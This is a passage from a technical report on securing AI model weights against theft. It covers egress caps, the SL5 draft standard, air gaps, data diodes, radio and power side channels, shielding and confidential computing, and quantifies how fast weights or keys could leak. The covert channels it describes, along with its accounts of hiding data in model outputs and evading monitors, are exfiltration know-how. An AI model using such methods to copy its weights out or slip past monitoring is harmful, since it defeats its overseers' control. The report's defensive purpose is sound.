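The ten bits in the title are answers to yes-or-no questions, as in the game of twenty questions. A small model (Claude Haiku) outside the protected environment drafts an answer to a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its draft. Inside, the strong model (Claude Opus) runs its own copy of the small model to reproduce the questions, so it has to send out only its ten replies, one bit each. The small model then uses them to revise its draft. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't, this fixed between 7 and 72 percent of Haiku's wrong answers, depending on the test.

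Haiku achieved most of that improvement without Opus. When it answered its own questions, it fixed 19 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 23 percent when Opus answered, and 36 percent on a set of programming tasks, compared with 38. On the hardest mathematics test it did better without Opus. Opus could also see the correct answer when it replied, which it couldn't in real use. Having Opus write the questions too helped much more on programming (51.5 percent), but then the questions would also have to cross the boundary, because the small model outside couldn't reproduce them. Rinberg and colleagues propose letting the most capable models communicate only through such yes-or-no answers, but on this evidence users would mostly get the small model's abilities.

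The two kinds of compression have opposite effects, and Greenblatt's example shows how they combine. GPT-4, which Brown and colleagues assume has 1.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 260 gigabytes at 1.15 bits per parameter. A GPT-6 a hundred times larger would therefore take up about 26 terabytes instead of 100. The table gives the share of the 8 billion books' worth of output that a thief would have to take over to steal the whole model.

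| Size of each output token | Total output | Share needed for 100 terabytes of weights | Share needed for 26 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 bits (uncompressed) | 1,700 terabytes | 6% | 1.5% |
| 1.5 bits | 150 terabytes | 67% | 17% |
| 1 bit | 100 terabytes | 100% | 26% |
| 0.1 bits | 10 terabytes | Impossible | Impossible |

If both sides use today's compression, the thief needs about a sixth of all the data the service sends. This is well short of the guarantee Greenblatt hoped for, but taking a sixth unnoticed is much harder than taking 1.5 percent. Compressing the answers also leaves less room to hide data in them. Text with hidden data is less predictable and compresses badly, so it uses up more of the cap and delays other users' answers.

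Real systems will do somewhat worse than these figures. The models inside and outside have to make identical predictions, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that small numerical differences between chips can garble everything that follows. Every message also has to carry some addressing data. Greenblatt proposes combining ten tokens from each of 128 conversations into one message of about 100 bits. He would also design a new network protocol for it, since the internet's usual one could add too much overhead.

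### The condition in the SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard builds on the same comparison. Its guidance for NIST control SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, calls for a physical limit on data leaving the weight enclave. Thiergart and colleagues say this approach depends on the protected models being "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and that the developer needs other controls where they aren't.

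The draft sets no figure for the cap. Developers are to choose one based on the model's size and the attackers they expect. Version 0.1, from March 2026, lists the thresholds as an open question, and the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*, a page from the draft's web edition, also leaves them open. No later version of the draft appears to be public.

The condition is easiest to meet when people inside the company are the main users, which is close to the draft's scenario of a developer whose models do much of its AI research. At 18 kilobits per second and 1.5 bits per token, about a billion tokens a day can leave the enclave, far more than a research staff could read. Output for other machines is harder to fit under the cap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping data-intensive systems inside the enclave, removing the model's reasoning from its answers, and sending out only high-level experiment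 plans for weaker models outside to carry out.

A heavily used public service does not meet this condition. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, the service sends out 3 terabytes a day, and a line with just enough capacity for that could carry a terabyte of weights in eight hours. Compressing the answers to 1.5 bits per token lowers the rate the service needs to about 12 megabits per second, at which the theft would take about a week. That rate is still roughly a hundred times the rate at which stealing a plain copy would take two years.

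A limit on outbound data also protects small models poorly. They have fewer parameters to steal, and because they are cheap to run, developers use them to generate far more text, which requires a higher limit. Greenblatt expected his scheme to work less well for them. A thief inside the servers could send out a model with 8 billion parameters, at one byte each, over a 1-megabit-per-second line in 18 hours. They could also distil a large model into a small one and steal that. Greenblatt thinks this would be hard to hide, since it would occupy many chips for a long time, and no easier than training a model elsewhere.

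The condition can fail even for a very large model if most of it is public. When a developer adapts an open model, a thief has to take only the changes. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a d × k table of weights unchanged and trains two smaller tables, d × r and r × k, which together have r(d + k) weights. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 and r = 16, the additions are 1/256 the size of the original. At that ratio, the additions to a one-terabyte model would total about 4 gigabytes. The same problem arises if an earlier version of a closed model has already leaked and the new one is a light revision of it.

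The cap also restricts legitimate training across several sites, because the sites have to exchange parameter updates, and a full set of updates can be as large as the weights themselves. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their limit, and they offer daily deliveries of updates on physical media as a speculative alternative.

### A cap protects only large secrets

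Developers also have secrets much smaller than a model. The sizes below are illustrative, and the times again assume that the thief can use all of the outbound bandwidth.

| Secret | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 100 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, a trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| Weights, 8 billion parameters | 8 gigabytes | 18 hours | 7 days |
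| LoRA changes to a public terabyte model | 4 gigabytes | 9 hours | 4 days |
| Algorithmic insight, ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 0.24 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Encryption key, 256 bits | 32 bytes | 0.0003 seconds | 0.003 seconds |

The cap would have to be 0.03 bits per second to delay the theft of ten pages of text for 93 days, which is too low for any practical use. Research ideas therefore need other protection, and a developer can't claim that its egress limit covers them.

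The last row also applies to encrypted copies other than the hand-carried drives. A thief might get one from a backup at another site or from traffic recorded between two buildings, and would then need only the 32-byte key, which is too small for any usable cap to stop. A developer relying on a cap should therefore treat every encrypted copy outside the enclave as if the weights in it had already left, unless hardware protects the key from both copying and misuse.

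### Exits, resets and slow theft

The rate in the formula is the total across all exits. Four lines of 1 megabit per second reduce the 93 days to 23, and one forgotten management port that runs at 1 gigabit per second reduces them to about two hours. The total also includes the exits at every site that holds the model. If ten data centres run the same weights, the thief can take a different tenth from each, so ten equal caps protect the model no better than one cap ten times as high.

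Greenblatt would enclose the data centre in thick concrete, with a single entrance for people, electricity and data cables. Optical splitters would send a copy of the outgoing signal to several independent monitors, some from unusual manufacturers in case the standard parts contain backdoors. Even if all the monitoring failed, the upload cable would be too slow to carry the weights out in a reasonable time. Remote administration would also use some of the cable's capacity. Greenblatt thinks it needs very little, but one reader pointed out that employees often download large test results and server logs to their own machines, a habit that would have to change.

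A slow cable also limits the data a thief can encode in the gaps between messages, which a device that counts bytes misses, because the line's physical capacity limits everything anyone can signal over it. Greenblatt's remedy for timing signals may require keeping the computers that operate the cable uncompromised, which is impossible when all the software is compromised. The cable's capacity doesn't limit what leaks by radio or through the power supply.

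Limits on the total amount of data are more fragile than limits on the rate. A slow line stays slow after a restart, but a limit on the total depends on a stored count of how much data has already left. If a restart erases the count, an attacker can force one and begin again at zero. If a program stores the count, the attacker can rewrite it. The limit holds only if a circuit keeps the count through a power cut and only a person on site can reset it. Daily allowances have the same weakness by design because their count resets every day, so an attacker can take a terabyte in 100 days without exceeding a limit of 10 gigabytes a day.

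Alarms also tend to miss slow theft. In the discussion of Greenblatt's proposal, a reader imagined every conversation leaking 128 bytes. At a billion conversations a month, an attacker would have a complete 0.64-terabyte model in five months. A year-long theft succeeds 69 percent of the time if the chance of detection is 0.1 percent per day, but less than 3 percent of the time if it is 1 percent per day. A low cap gives monitoring more days to detect the theft, but when all the software is compromised, those odds apply only if the monitoring runs on something the attacker can't reach.

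A developer might try to make the thief start over by changing the weights regularly. The developer can rearrange or rotate the numbers inside a model without changing its answers, so that pieces stolen in different weeks no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief can partly reverse such a rotation with standard linear algebra. They recovered a working version of one layer with little effort, though a whole model seemed much harder. The defense also relies on a program to rotate the weights, and an attacker who controls that program can switch it off.

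### Anthropic's egress controls

At least one developer has put such a limit into practice. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls that the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model in May of that year. They include limits on the flow of data out of the environments where the weights are kept. Anthropic called these egress controls "preliminary" and more experimental than the rest, most of which follow practices established elsewhere.

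Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before anyone noticed, even after compromising its systems significantly in other ways. In 2025 it presented this as a goal and did not claim to have reached it. It did report an immediate benefit, because its staff had to find out what data was leaving and why before they could set limits. Anthropic also said that it may eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and that the limits are a step in that direction.

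Anthropic gives no rate for the cap and doesn't explain what enforces it. Its announcement of the controls describes security systems that can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use, which sounds at least partly like software. The limit itself might be a firewall rule, a switch setting or a slow line, and only the slow line would still hold if all the software were compromised. The 2025 report also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work still to do on its controls in general, and any exception to an egress limit would increase the total amount of data that could leave.

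This does not mean that Anthropic failed to meet its own standard, which covers criminals, corporate spies and untargeted state operations but not states that target the company specifically. Its staff have also kept working on egress limits. In a 2026 paper, Rinberg and colleagues, including two co-authors from Anthropic, call these limits a promising defence and cite the company's 2025 controls as an example, but do not explain how Anthropic enforces them.

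## What do disconnection, one-way links and shielding guarantee?

Anthropic says it may eventually move the weights to a network with no outside connection. This would lower the cap on outbound network traffic to zero, and no program could raise it. But data could still leave on a drive, through a connection that the staff forgot about, or as a faint radio signal from the servers.

### Air gaps and how attackers cross them

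An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside. Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices from the rooms housing the protected network, and want the wireless features of other equipment there "physically removed or disabled". An attacker can turn a radio or connection port back on if it was disabled only in software.

Permitted wireless traffic is also a risk. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) describes an attack on devices that run a model and communicate wirelessly. In hardware tests with a strong signal, the stolen copy was as accurate as the original.

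Without a radio link, an attacker needs a person or device to carry code or data across the gap. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, where the control computers had no internet connection. The worm spread on USB drives and used a flaw in Windows that ran its code as soon as someone opened the drive's folder. Inside the plant, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Its instructions were built in, so it didn't need to communicate with the attackers.

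To steal the weights, an attacker must get into the system and then get a large file out, while sabotage only requires getting in. Hand-carried drives can easily hold that file, so if people use them to move data across an air gap, the gap protects the weights only as well as the rules for handling the drives do.

An attacker may also be able to send commands across the gap once malicious code is inside. In *Talking to the Airgap*, Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025) showed that malicious code can turn small devices without radios into radio receivers, because the wiring on their circuit boards picks up signals by accident. The attacker could then tell the code when to act, for instance when an accomplice is close enough to listen.

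The most common weakness in disconnection is probably a link that people have forgotten or chosen to tolerate. Physical air gaps are rare outside military and similar settings, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for data centre operators. Many operators try to keep the controls for power and cooling apart from their other computers, but connect the two for reporting, management or maintenance, using USB drives, software interfaces or remote-access portals. The briefing offers an analyst's judgement without survey figures, and it concerns building controls rather than weights.

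But the same pressure exists in AI data centres. In a March 2026 pilot, an AI system reduced temperature spikes by 75 to 80 percent by directing cooling to Nvidia chips before they heated up. Uptime Intelligence expects such systems to need a continuous two-way connection between the chips' racks and the cooling controller. If that controller also sends data to an outside network, the weights are no longer behind an air gap.

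Even an accurate temperature or power reading can carry stolen data, because an attacker who controls the chips can change the reading by varying their workload. If one 16-bit reading leaves the site every second, the readings can carry at most 16 bits per second. At that rate, sending a terabyte of weights would take about 16,000 years, but sending a 256-bit key would take 16 seconds. If the attacker also controls the computer that sends the readings, the limit is the full speed of its network port.

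Guo and Tomlinson leave the building and its power and cooling systems to a separate NIST effort, so their draft on AI data centres doesn't cover these connections.

A system described as "air-gapped" can also have links to other systems. Thiergart and colleagues use the term both for the SL5 network, which is the protected network as a whole, and for the weight enclaves inside it. But the SL5 network joins distant sites over encrypted connections, and each enclave exchanges code, requests and answers with the rest of the network. Neither therefore has the guarantee that physical disconnection provides. The enclave is protected by the cap on its outbound link, and the connections between sites depend on the encryption devices.

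### Data diodes

A data diode lets data pass in one direction only. In the usual optical design, a single glass fibre connects a light source on the sending side to a light sensor on the receiving side. An ordinary fibre link has a source and a sensor at each end. No program can reverse the flow through a diode, because the receiving side has no light source and the sending side has no sensor.

A diode complicates communication because most network protocols rely on the receiver to confirm what has arrived and ask again for anything lost. Instead, a computer on the sending side has to issue the confirmations, and the sender adds redundant data so that the receiver can repair small losses. An attacker who controls these computers can corrupt or stop the transfer but still can't send anything back through the diode.

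Some "one-way" links are enforced only by software. Uptime Intelligence lists diode hardware from Owl Cyber Defense and Waterfall Security alongside Modius OpenData, a software platform that provides a one-way path for telemetry. Like a firewall that permits only outgoing connections, such a path fails when all the software is compromised, because the cable can carry data in both directions.

Hardware diodes can also leave a return path for data. If an engineer makes one from ordinary optical modules by leaving the return fibre unplugged, anyone who plugs that fibre in restores a two-way link. If both halves of the diode connect to the same management network, data can flow back over that network.

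A diode's protection against theft depends on its direction. An inward diode lets prompts, code and training data reach the weights and lets nothing out. This prevents theft over that link, but it also stops the model's answers from leaving. It could suit a training run whose results stay inside, or a model whose users sit in the same protected room. Malicious code can still enter with the data and compromise the servers.

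An outward diode lets the answers out and keeps commands and malicious code from entering over that link. Operators use outward diodes to protect power and cooling controls, where the main danger is interference from outside. But stolen weights can leave the same way the answers do. A 1-gigabit-per-second outward diode can carry out a terabyte in 2.2 hours. The diode limits theft only if its hardware also caps the data rate.

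A developer with outside users needs traffic in both directions. Two opposite diodes together make a two-way connection, but they let engineers set a separate speed for each direction. Users could send in long documents over a fast inward diode, while answers leave over an outward line that can't exceed 100 kilobits per second. The attacker could send in commands freely but would need 2.5 years to get a terabyte out over the slow line, because the inward diode stops data from leaving over the fast one.

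### Signals from the equipment itself

Diodes and air gaps control only the links that somebody built. Equipment also produces emanations, unintended signals that can carry information. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used the codename TEMPEST for this field, and the name now also covers the protective measures. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an early public demonstration from 1985, in which the researcher Wim van Eck showed that an antenna outside a building could pick up enough stray radio energy to reconstruct what was on a computer screen inside.

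Van Eck only picked up signals that the equipment was already emitting, but an attacker who controls the software can make the equipment transmit data. Busy circuits draw more power, give off more heat and emit different radio signals than idle ones, so a program can encode ones and zeros by varying its workload. It can also send data by blinking indicator lights or changing the speed of a fan. *MAGNETO* (2018) credits Kuhn and Anderson with showing in 1998 that attackers can control the radio emissions of computer displays. Researchers have since tried to transmit data with most other parts of a computer.

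The table gives rates that researchers achieved with ordinary equipment, without hidden transmitters. MIRI reports the radio, power and magnetic results. The fastest of these, a 2020 experiment called BitJabber, used a computer's memory chips as the transmitter. *LED-it-GO* (2017) measured the light on a hard drive and also lists the heat channel. *DiskFiltration* (2016) cites the sound result, and *SPECTER* (2026) switched the power to USB ports on and off. The last two columns assume the attacker can sustain the highest published rate without errors or pauses.

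| Channel | Highest rate | Test conditions | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory chips | 300 kilobits per second | Receiver right beside the computer | 10 months | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Radio from memory chips | 100 kilobits per second | Through 15 cm of concrete | 2.5 years | 0.003 seconds |
| Light on a hard drive | 4,000 bits per second | Receiver in line of sight | 63 years | 0.06 seconds |
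| Power line | 1,000 bits per second | Software varies the processor's power use | 254 years | 0.26 seconds |
| Magnetic field | 40 bits per second | 1.5 metres, through a metal cage | 6,300 years | 6 seconds |
| Sound | 20 bits per second | Between computers 19.7 metres apart | 12,700 years | 13 seconds |
| USB power | 1 bit per second | Selected devices plugged into the port | 254,000 years | 4 minutes |
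| Heat | 8 bits per hour | Between computers 40 cm apart | 114 million years | 32 hours |

Only the radio rates are high enough to matter for a terabyte of weights, and they are as high as a useful egress limit. If a developer caps the cable at 100 kilobits per second but leaves a server exposed to a receiver behind a concrete wall, the total outbound rate could double. Compressing the weights would shorten a theft by radio as well as by cable.

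However, every channel in the table can leak a key within two days, and most can do so in seconds. Channels far too slow for stealing the model itself therefore still endanger encrypted copies outside the enclave.

An attacker also needs a receiver nearby. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* concludes that short range and low speed limit these methods in practice. *VisiSploit* (2016) puts the effective distance at about 5 to 10 metres for radio, 15 metres for sound and 40 centimetres for heat. In the BitJabber tests, a standard metal computer case limited the range to about 3 metres, while a case with a glass panel allowed more than 8 metres.

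Such distances depend on the receivers that researchers used as well as on the physics. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) notes that earlier radio channels typically needed bulky specialist receivers within 10 metres. Standard receivers for LoRa, a long-range radio system, can pick up its signals over long distances and through thick concrete walls. The receiver can also be a smartwatch, as in *SmartAttack* (2025), or another server. *BitWhisper* (2015), which describes the heat channel, used the temperature sensors already inside two neighbouring computers.

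Hidden hardware would allow much higher rates. MIRI lists purpose-built ultrasonic devices that sent 180 kilobits per second through 6 metres of air and 17 megabits per second through 63.5 millimetres of steel, and notes that household power-line adapters reach several megabits per second. At 17 megabits per second, a terabyte takes five and a half days. Software alone can't add an ultrasonic transmitter to a server, so an attacker would need physical entry or altered equipment to reach these rates. An emanation limit calculated for stock hardware therefore holds only while nobody has tampered with that hardware.

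### Listening without compromised software

Researchers have also tried to recover weights from computers that run normal software. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) measured the radio emissions of Nvidia chips. They placed a probe directly over a small Jetson chip and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny image-recognition network. They knew the inputs, so they could calculate the signals that each possible value of a weight would produce. They took the value whose predicted signals best matched the measurements as the likely weight.

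Horvath and colleagues then placed an antenna 100 centimetres from an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, with a sheet of glass in between. The card was running Llama 3.2, an open language model with a billion parameters. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights in a group, and looked for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. With 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked near the top.

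That falls far short of stealing a model, and Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the distant signal isn't yet practical. Their close-range method could become a threat to models adapted from an open one, since the attacker needs only the weights that changed. They say metal shielding would prevent the distant attack.

Listeners can learn other things more easily. The RTX 4090's radio signal clearly showed how many words or word fragments it produced. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) recovered the words that a model generated, and the general meaning of the user's prompt, from the emissions of a small device's processor. These attacks reveal conversations rather than weights. An attacker who controls all the software and wants the weights would do better to send them out deliberately than to wait for them to leak.

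### How much shielding and distance reduce a signal

A metal enclosure weakens radio signals whatever the software inside it does. Engineers measure the reduction in decibels:

attenuation = 10 × log₁₀(power without the shield / power with the shield)

Every 10 decibels of shielding divides a signal's power by ten, so 80 decibels divides it by 100 million. In open space, power also falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver ten times as far away gets a hundredth of the power, a loss of 20 decibels. An 80-decibel enclosure therefore weakens a signal as much as moving the receiver from 8 metres away to 80 kilometres away in open space.

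The formula for the capacity of a line, C = B log₂(1 + S/N), also applies to radio, so we can use it to calculate how much shielding slows a theft. Suppose a server can use a band 100 kilohertz wide (B), and without a shield its signal reaches the receiver with 10,000 times the power of the noise (S/N).

| Attenuation | Signal power divided by noise power | Highest possible rate | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for a 256-bit key |
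|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1.3 megabits per second | 70 days | 0.0002 seconds |
| 20 decibels | 100 | 670 kilobits per second | 139 days | 0.0004 seconds |
| 40 decibels | 1 | 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 0.003 seconds |
| 60 decibels | 0.01 | 1.4 kilobits per second | 177 years | 0.2 seconds |
| 80 decibels | 0.0001 | 14 bits per second | 17,600 years | 18 seconds |
| 100 decibels | 0.000001 | 0.14 bits per second | 1.8 million years | 30 minutes |

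A weak shield achieves little against a strong signal, since the first 20 decibels only halve the leak rate. Once the signal is weaker than the noise, each further 10 decibels cut the rate by about a factor of ten. Like a slow cable, shielding limits how fast data leaks but doesn't stop the leak. In this example, 60 decibels are ample to protect the weights, but even 100 might not protect a key from a patient and extremely skilled listener.

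By MIRI's figures, a millimetre of solid steel would absorb more than 1,200 decibels at the frequency BitJabber used. Real enclosures fall far short of that because they need doors, air vents and openings for cables. Even an 80-decibel rack provides hardly any shielding while a technician has it open, and the radio channel from the memory chips can send a key in a few thousandths of a second. The technician can prevent this by switching off the servers before opening the door.

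Metal generally blocks signals, but slowly alternating magnetic fields can pass through it. MIRI cites measurements in which a centimetre of copper barely weakened fields that alternated fewer than 200 times a second, but stopped fields that alternated 100,000 times a second. This is how the magnetic channel in the table got through a metal cage. Slow fields can't carry much data, so they threaten keys but not models.

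A defender can also add noise. MIRI proposes transmitters that jam the inside of the enclosure and sensors that subtract the known jamming signal and detect anything left over. If the jamming is about 1.4 million times as strong as the hidden signal, that signal can carry no more than 1 kilobit per second over a 1-gigahertz band. But a jammer that runs updatable code is a software control, since an attacker could turn it off or predict its noise.

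MIRI designed its proposal to check whether a country is keeping to an agreement on AI, rather than to prevent weight theft. It tolerates leaks of a few kilobits per second and relies on a cheater stopping after being caught once. At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each would take more than three years to leak, but a key would take a twentieth of a second. A thief who gets the weights out has also succeeded, even if someone notices later. The physics still applies to weight theft, but the permitted leak rate is too high where keys also need protection.

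### Power lines and cable runs

A shielded rack still needs electricity, and its power cables can carry a signal out. Filters let the low-frequency mains current through and weaken higher-frequency signals, but MIRI points out that even filters built to TEMPEST requirements usually let some kilohertz frequencies through.

If that leaves a band of 10 kilohertz, and the signal has between one and a hundred times the power of the noise, each cable could carry 10 to 67 kilobits per second. MIRI counts 64 power cables for a group of eight Nvidia racks, so together they could carry up to 4.3 megabits per second. Sending a terabyte at that rate would take about three weeks.

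This ceiling is theoretical. The published attack reached only 1 kilobit per second, and nobody has shown that software could use 64 cables separately and at full speed. Still, the ceiling is higher than many sensible network egress limits. MIRI suggests adding noise to each power cable and monitoring it for other signals, which it expects would lower the ceiling to tens of bits per second. The device that does this would again have to be out of reach of the attacker's software.

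Outsiders may try to tap data cables. A protected distribution system guards against this by running the cable inside hardened pipe or fitting it with alarms that react to tampering. US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence require such a system only for unencrypted traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues require one for all weight enclave traffic that leaves the hardened area, even if it is encrypted.

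That stricter rule makes sense under total software compromise, because the pipe keeps an accomplice away from the cable even if the attacker already has the keys. But the pipe's alarm depends on the computer that reports it, which may also be compromised, and someone still has to respond. A developer also can't lay and guard such a pipe across a continent. Thiergart and colleagues intend these cable runs for nearby connections and leave open whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states.

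### What the SL5 draft requires and leaves open

The draft combines most of these measures in Red Zones, the hardened areas for all equipment on the SL5 network. It bases them on ICD 705, the US intelligence directive for rooms where people handle classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling have to form an unbroken enclosure that muffles sound. The draft allows windows only where safety codes require them, and those windows can't open and need shielding against radio and light. Builders also have to add radio shielding, and dedicated power conditioning that keeps outsiders from learning anything from the power line.

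Inside the Red Zone, the systems that process the weights go into shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, a specification for radio-shielded enclosures. The rack and the room weaken a signal one after the other, so the reductions in decibels roughly add up. An attacker who controls every program in the building can't change the rack or the room, so they are some of the most dependable controls in the draft.

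Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided how much the racks must weaken a signal, and list both the full NSA specification and a reduced one as options. MIRI cites tests in which enclosures designed for NSA 94-106 weakened signals by 100 decibels between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz. It warns that AI racks need strong airflow, heavy power cables and many optical fibres, which make that level harder to reach. ETS-Lindgren's *Model 5261-1 Shielded Rack Enclosure* (2026), a manufacturer's datasheet, rates a full-height rack with power filters and openings for fibre at "up to 80 dB". That is the best case, and a buyer would have to measure the rack again with its cooling and cables in place.

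Other open questions in the draft affect the physical guarantee. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled which TEMPEST zone the Red Zones belong to, whether the enclaves need their own rack, room or building, or how to separate power and cooling systems that several Red Zones share. They also ask whether certification of the site by a developer's own security chief, without the government, can provide meaningful assurance.

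The right level of shielding depends on how strongly a whole cluster can transmit, which nobody seems to have measured publicly. Horvath and colleagues tested single chips, and BitJabber used ordinary computer memory. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attacks that exploit its emissions, and that outside researchers have trouble studying it because the designs are secret.

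An attacker who controls all the chips in a large cluster can make them send the same message. Otherwise, thousands of chips doing different work could drown out any one signal, which might make a cluster safer than a single computer. If a thousand servers together produced a thousand times the power, the signal would be 30 decibels stronger. In the earlier example, a terabyte would then leave a 60-decibel rack in about nine months instead of 177 years, and an 80-decibel rack in about 18 years. The choice between the full and the reduced specification could therefore decide whether the weights are safe, although nobody has shown that servers can coordinate their signals this well.

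Some of the expertise needed to settle this is secret because the NSA's detailed TEMPEST specifications are classified. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, urges the US government to release or license its technology for controlling emissions, and to set up test sites where specialists can attack AI hardware and measure what leaks. Testing a full rack, and then several racks transmitting together, would give developers a numerical target for the enclosures before they order them.

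## What does isolation built into processors and accelerators guarantee?

Shielding keeps signals inside a rack but doesn't stop software running there from reading the weights. Chips need a readable copy of the weights, and on an ordinary server an attacker who controls the operating system can read that copy too. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. It is a region of a processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Confidential computing means running sensitive work in TEEs.

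Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run an AI model this way. In its threat model, the attacker controls the network, the storage and every machine in the system, including those that host the TEEs, but cannot get inside the TEEs themselves. Under total software compromise, the attacker can also change most of the code inside a TEE.

### From the encrypted file to the answer

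The weights start as an encrypted file on ordinary storage. An attacker who controls the host can copy, damage or delete the file. The copy is useless without the key, but the attacker can keep it for years in case the key leaks or somebody breaks the encryption.

When the accelerator starts, its root of trust checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware. The attacker can restart the chip as often as they like, or keep it from starting, but can't make it accept unsigned code.

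The chip also measures each piece of code as it loads by computing a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the code. The attacker can load different code, but any change to the code changes the fingerprint. SHA-384, a common hash, produces 384-bit fingerprints, so finding a second program with the same fingerprint as a given one would take around 2^384 attempts.

The chip then uses a private key built into its hardware to sign a report containing the fingerprints and a public key that the TEE has just created for this session. This signed report is the attestation. A TEE usually has no network connection, so the report travels through the host. The attacker can delay or discard it, but any change makes the signature invalid. Resending an old report doesn't help, because the attacker lacks the private key that matches the public key in it.

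The attestation report goes to a key service, a separate system that holds the key to the weights. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved code. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the session's public key and sends it back, so the host sees only an encrypted key. The attacker's best option at this step is to take advantage of an outdated list. If the list still includes a version with a known flaw, the attacker can start that version, let it obtain the key, and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The service also has to reject chips in debugging mode. On Nvidia's H100 accelerators, the attestation report shows whether that mode is on.

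Next, the TEE decrypts the weights into its own memory. Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerator to cut off the host's access to that memory before it decrypts anything, and to restore access only after it has encrypted any output. If the accelerator gets this order wrong even briefly, the host can read the weights.

During computation, the weights sit unencrypted in the accelerator's memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that Nvidia's confidential computing controls who may read this memory but doesn't encrypt it, because the chip reads the weights for every token and encryption would slow each read too much. The host can't read the memory, but it still decides which jobs the accelerator runs and when, and it can measure how long they take.

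Finally, the accelerator encrypts the answer before sending it. The attacker can see how large each answer is and when it was sent, and can block answers. The attacker can also open an account and ask the model questions like any other customer.

### Code inside and outside the protected region

This design keeps the weights confidential even if an attacker controls the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the storage system, the network and the program that loads the TEE.

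The code inside the TEE, however, handles the decrypted weights. It includes the inference server, the math libraries, the program that communicates with the key service, and often a complete operating system. The accelerator's driver and firmware also have to work correctly. A flaw in any of these could let an attacker run code where the weights are decrypted. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application vulnerabilities among the risks its design doesn't cover.

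An attacker who controls the host is also well placed to find such flaws. Every prompt, file and network reply that enters the TEE passes through the host, so the attacker can alter anything that isn't encrypted or signed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in how the program inside the TEE reads its input could let the attacker take over the program or leak its memory.

Attestation doesn't detect an attacker who takes over a running program by exploiting a flaw in it. The chip fingerprints the code as it loads, and a later takeover doesn't change that fingerprint. Attestation proves which code started, but not that the code is free of flaws or still behaving as intended.

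An attacker who controls the computers that build the inner program can also add malicious code before the program is measured, and the developer will then approve the fingerprint of the altered version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that several parties build the program separately and compare the results, which should be identical. This helps if at least one party's computer is clean, but if the attacker controls them all, every copy will contain the same malicious code.

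The key service gives an attacker an even shorter route. It is usually a computer that runs software, so when all software is compromised, the attacker controls it and can request the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss three places to put the service: with the cloud provider, on the model owner's own machine, or inside the TEE. RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 effectively require the third option, with the key created in the TEE and never leaving it. The key's security then depends on the code inside the TEE instead of on a second computer.

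The table sorts the main guarantees by what enforces them.

| Guarantee | What enforces it | Group |
|---|---|---|
| The chip starts only firmware that the manufacturer signed | Permanent startup code and a key in the hardware | Hardware |
| Software can't copy the chip's identity key | A separate component with no way to output the key | Hardware, if the component's own code is permanent |
| The attestation names the code that loaded | Permanent code for the first stage, then each stage for the next | Hardware for the first stage, software after that |
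| Only approved code receives the key to the weights | The key service | Software |
| The host can't read the accelerator's memory | Circuits that firmware configures | Software, if an update can replace the firmware |
| The weights stay inside the TEE while the model runs | The inference server, its libraries and the driver | Software |

Most of the chain is therefore still software, running in a smaller, isolated environment. This isolation is useful because an attacker who has taken over the host needs a second flaw, in code that a developer can keep short and inspect closely. But the most important guarantee, that the weights don't leave, is in the last row.

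Some products sold as hardware isolation also depend on software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list Amazon's Nitro System among the hardware technologies for isolation, but they also note that the isolated program gets its attestation from the hypervisor, and that a flaw in the hypervisor could let an attacker break the isolation or forge the attestation's signature. Amazon can fairly say that an outside attacker will have a hard time reaching that hypervisor. But this report assumes that all software is compromised, so it counts Nitro's isolation as a software control.

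Jain and colleagues built CloakLM, a software control that scatters the weights around the accelerator's memory so that someone who copies the raw contents can't easily reassemble the model. They say it doesn't defend against an attacker who has fully compromised the serving machine's operating system, hypervisor or firmware.

### Whether the accelerator or the processor is in charge

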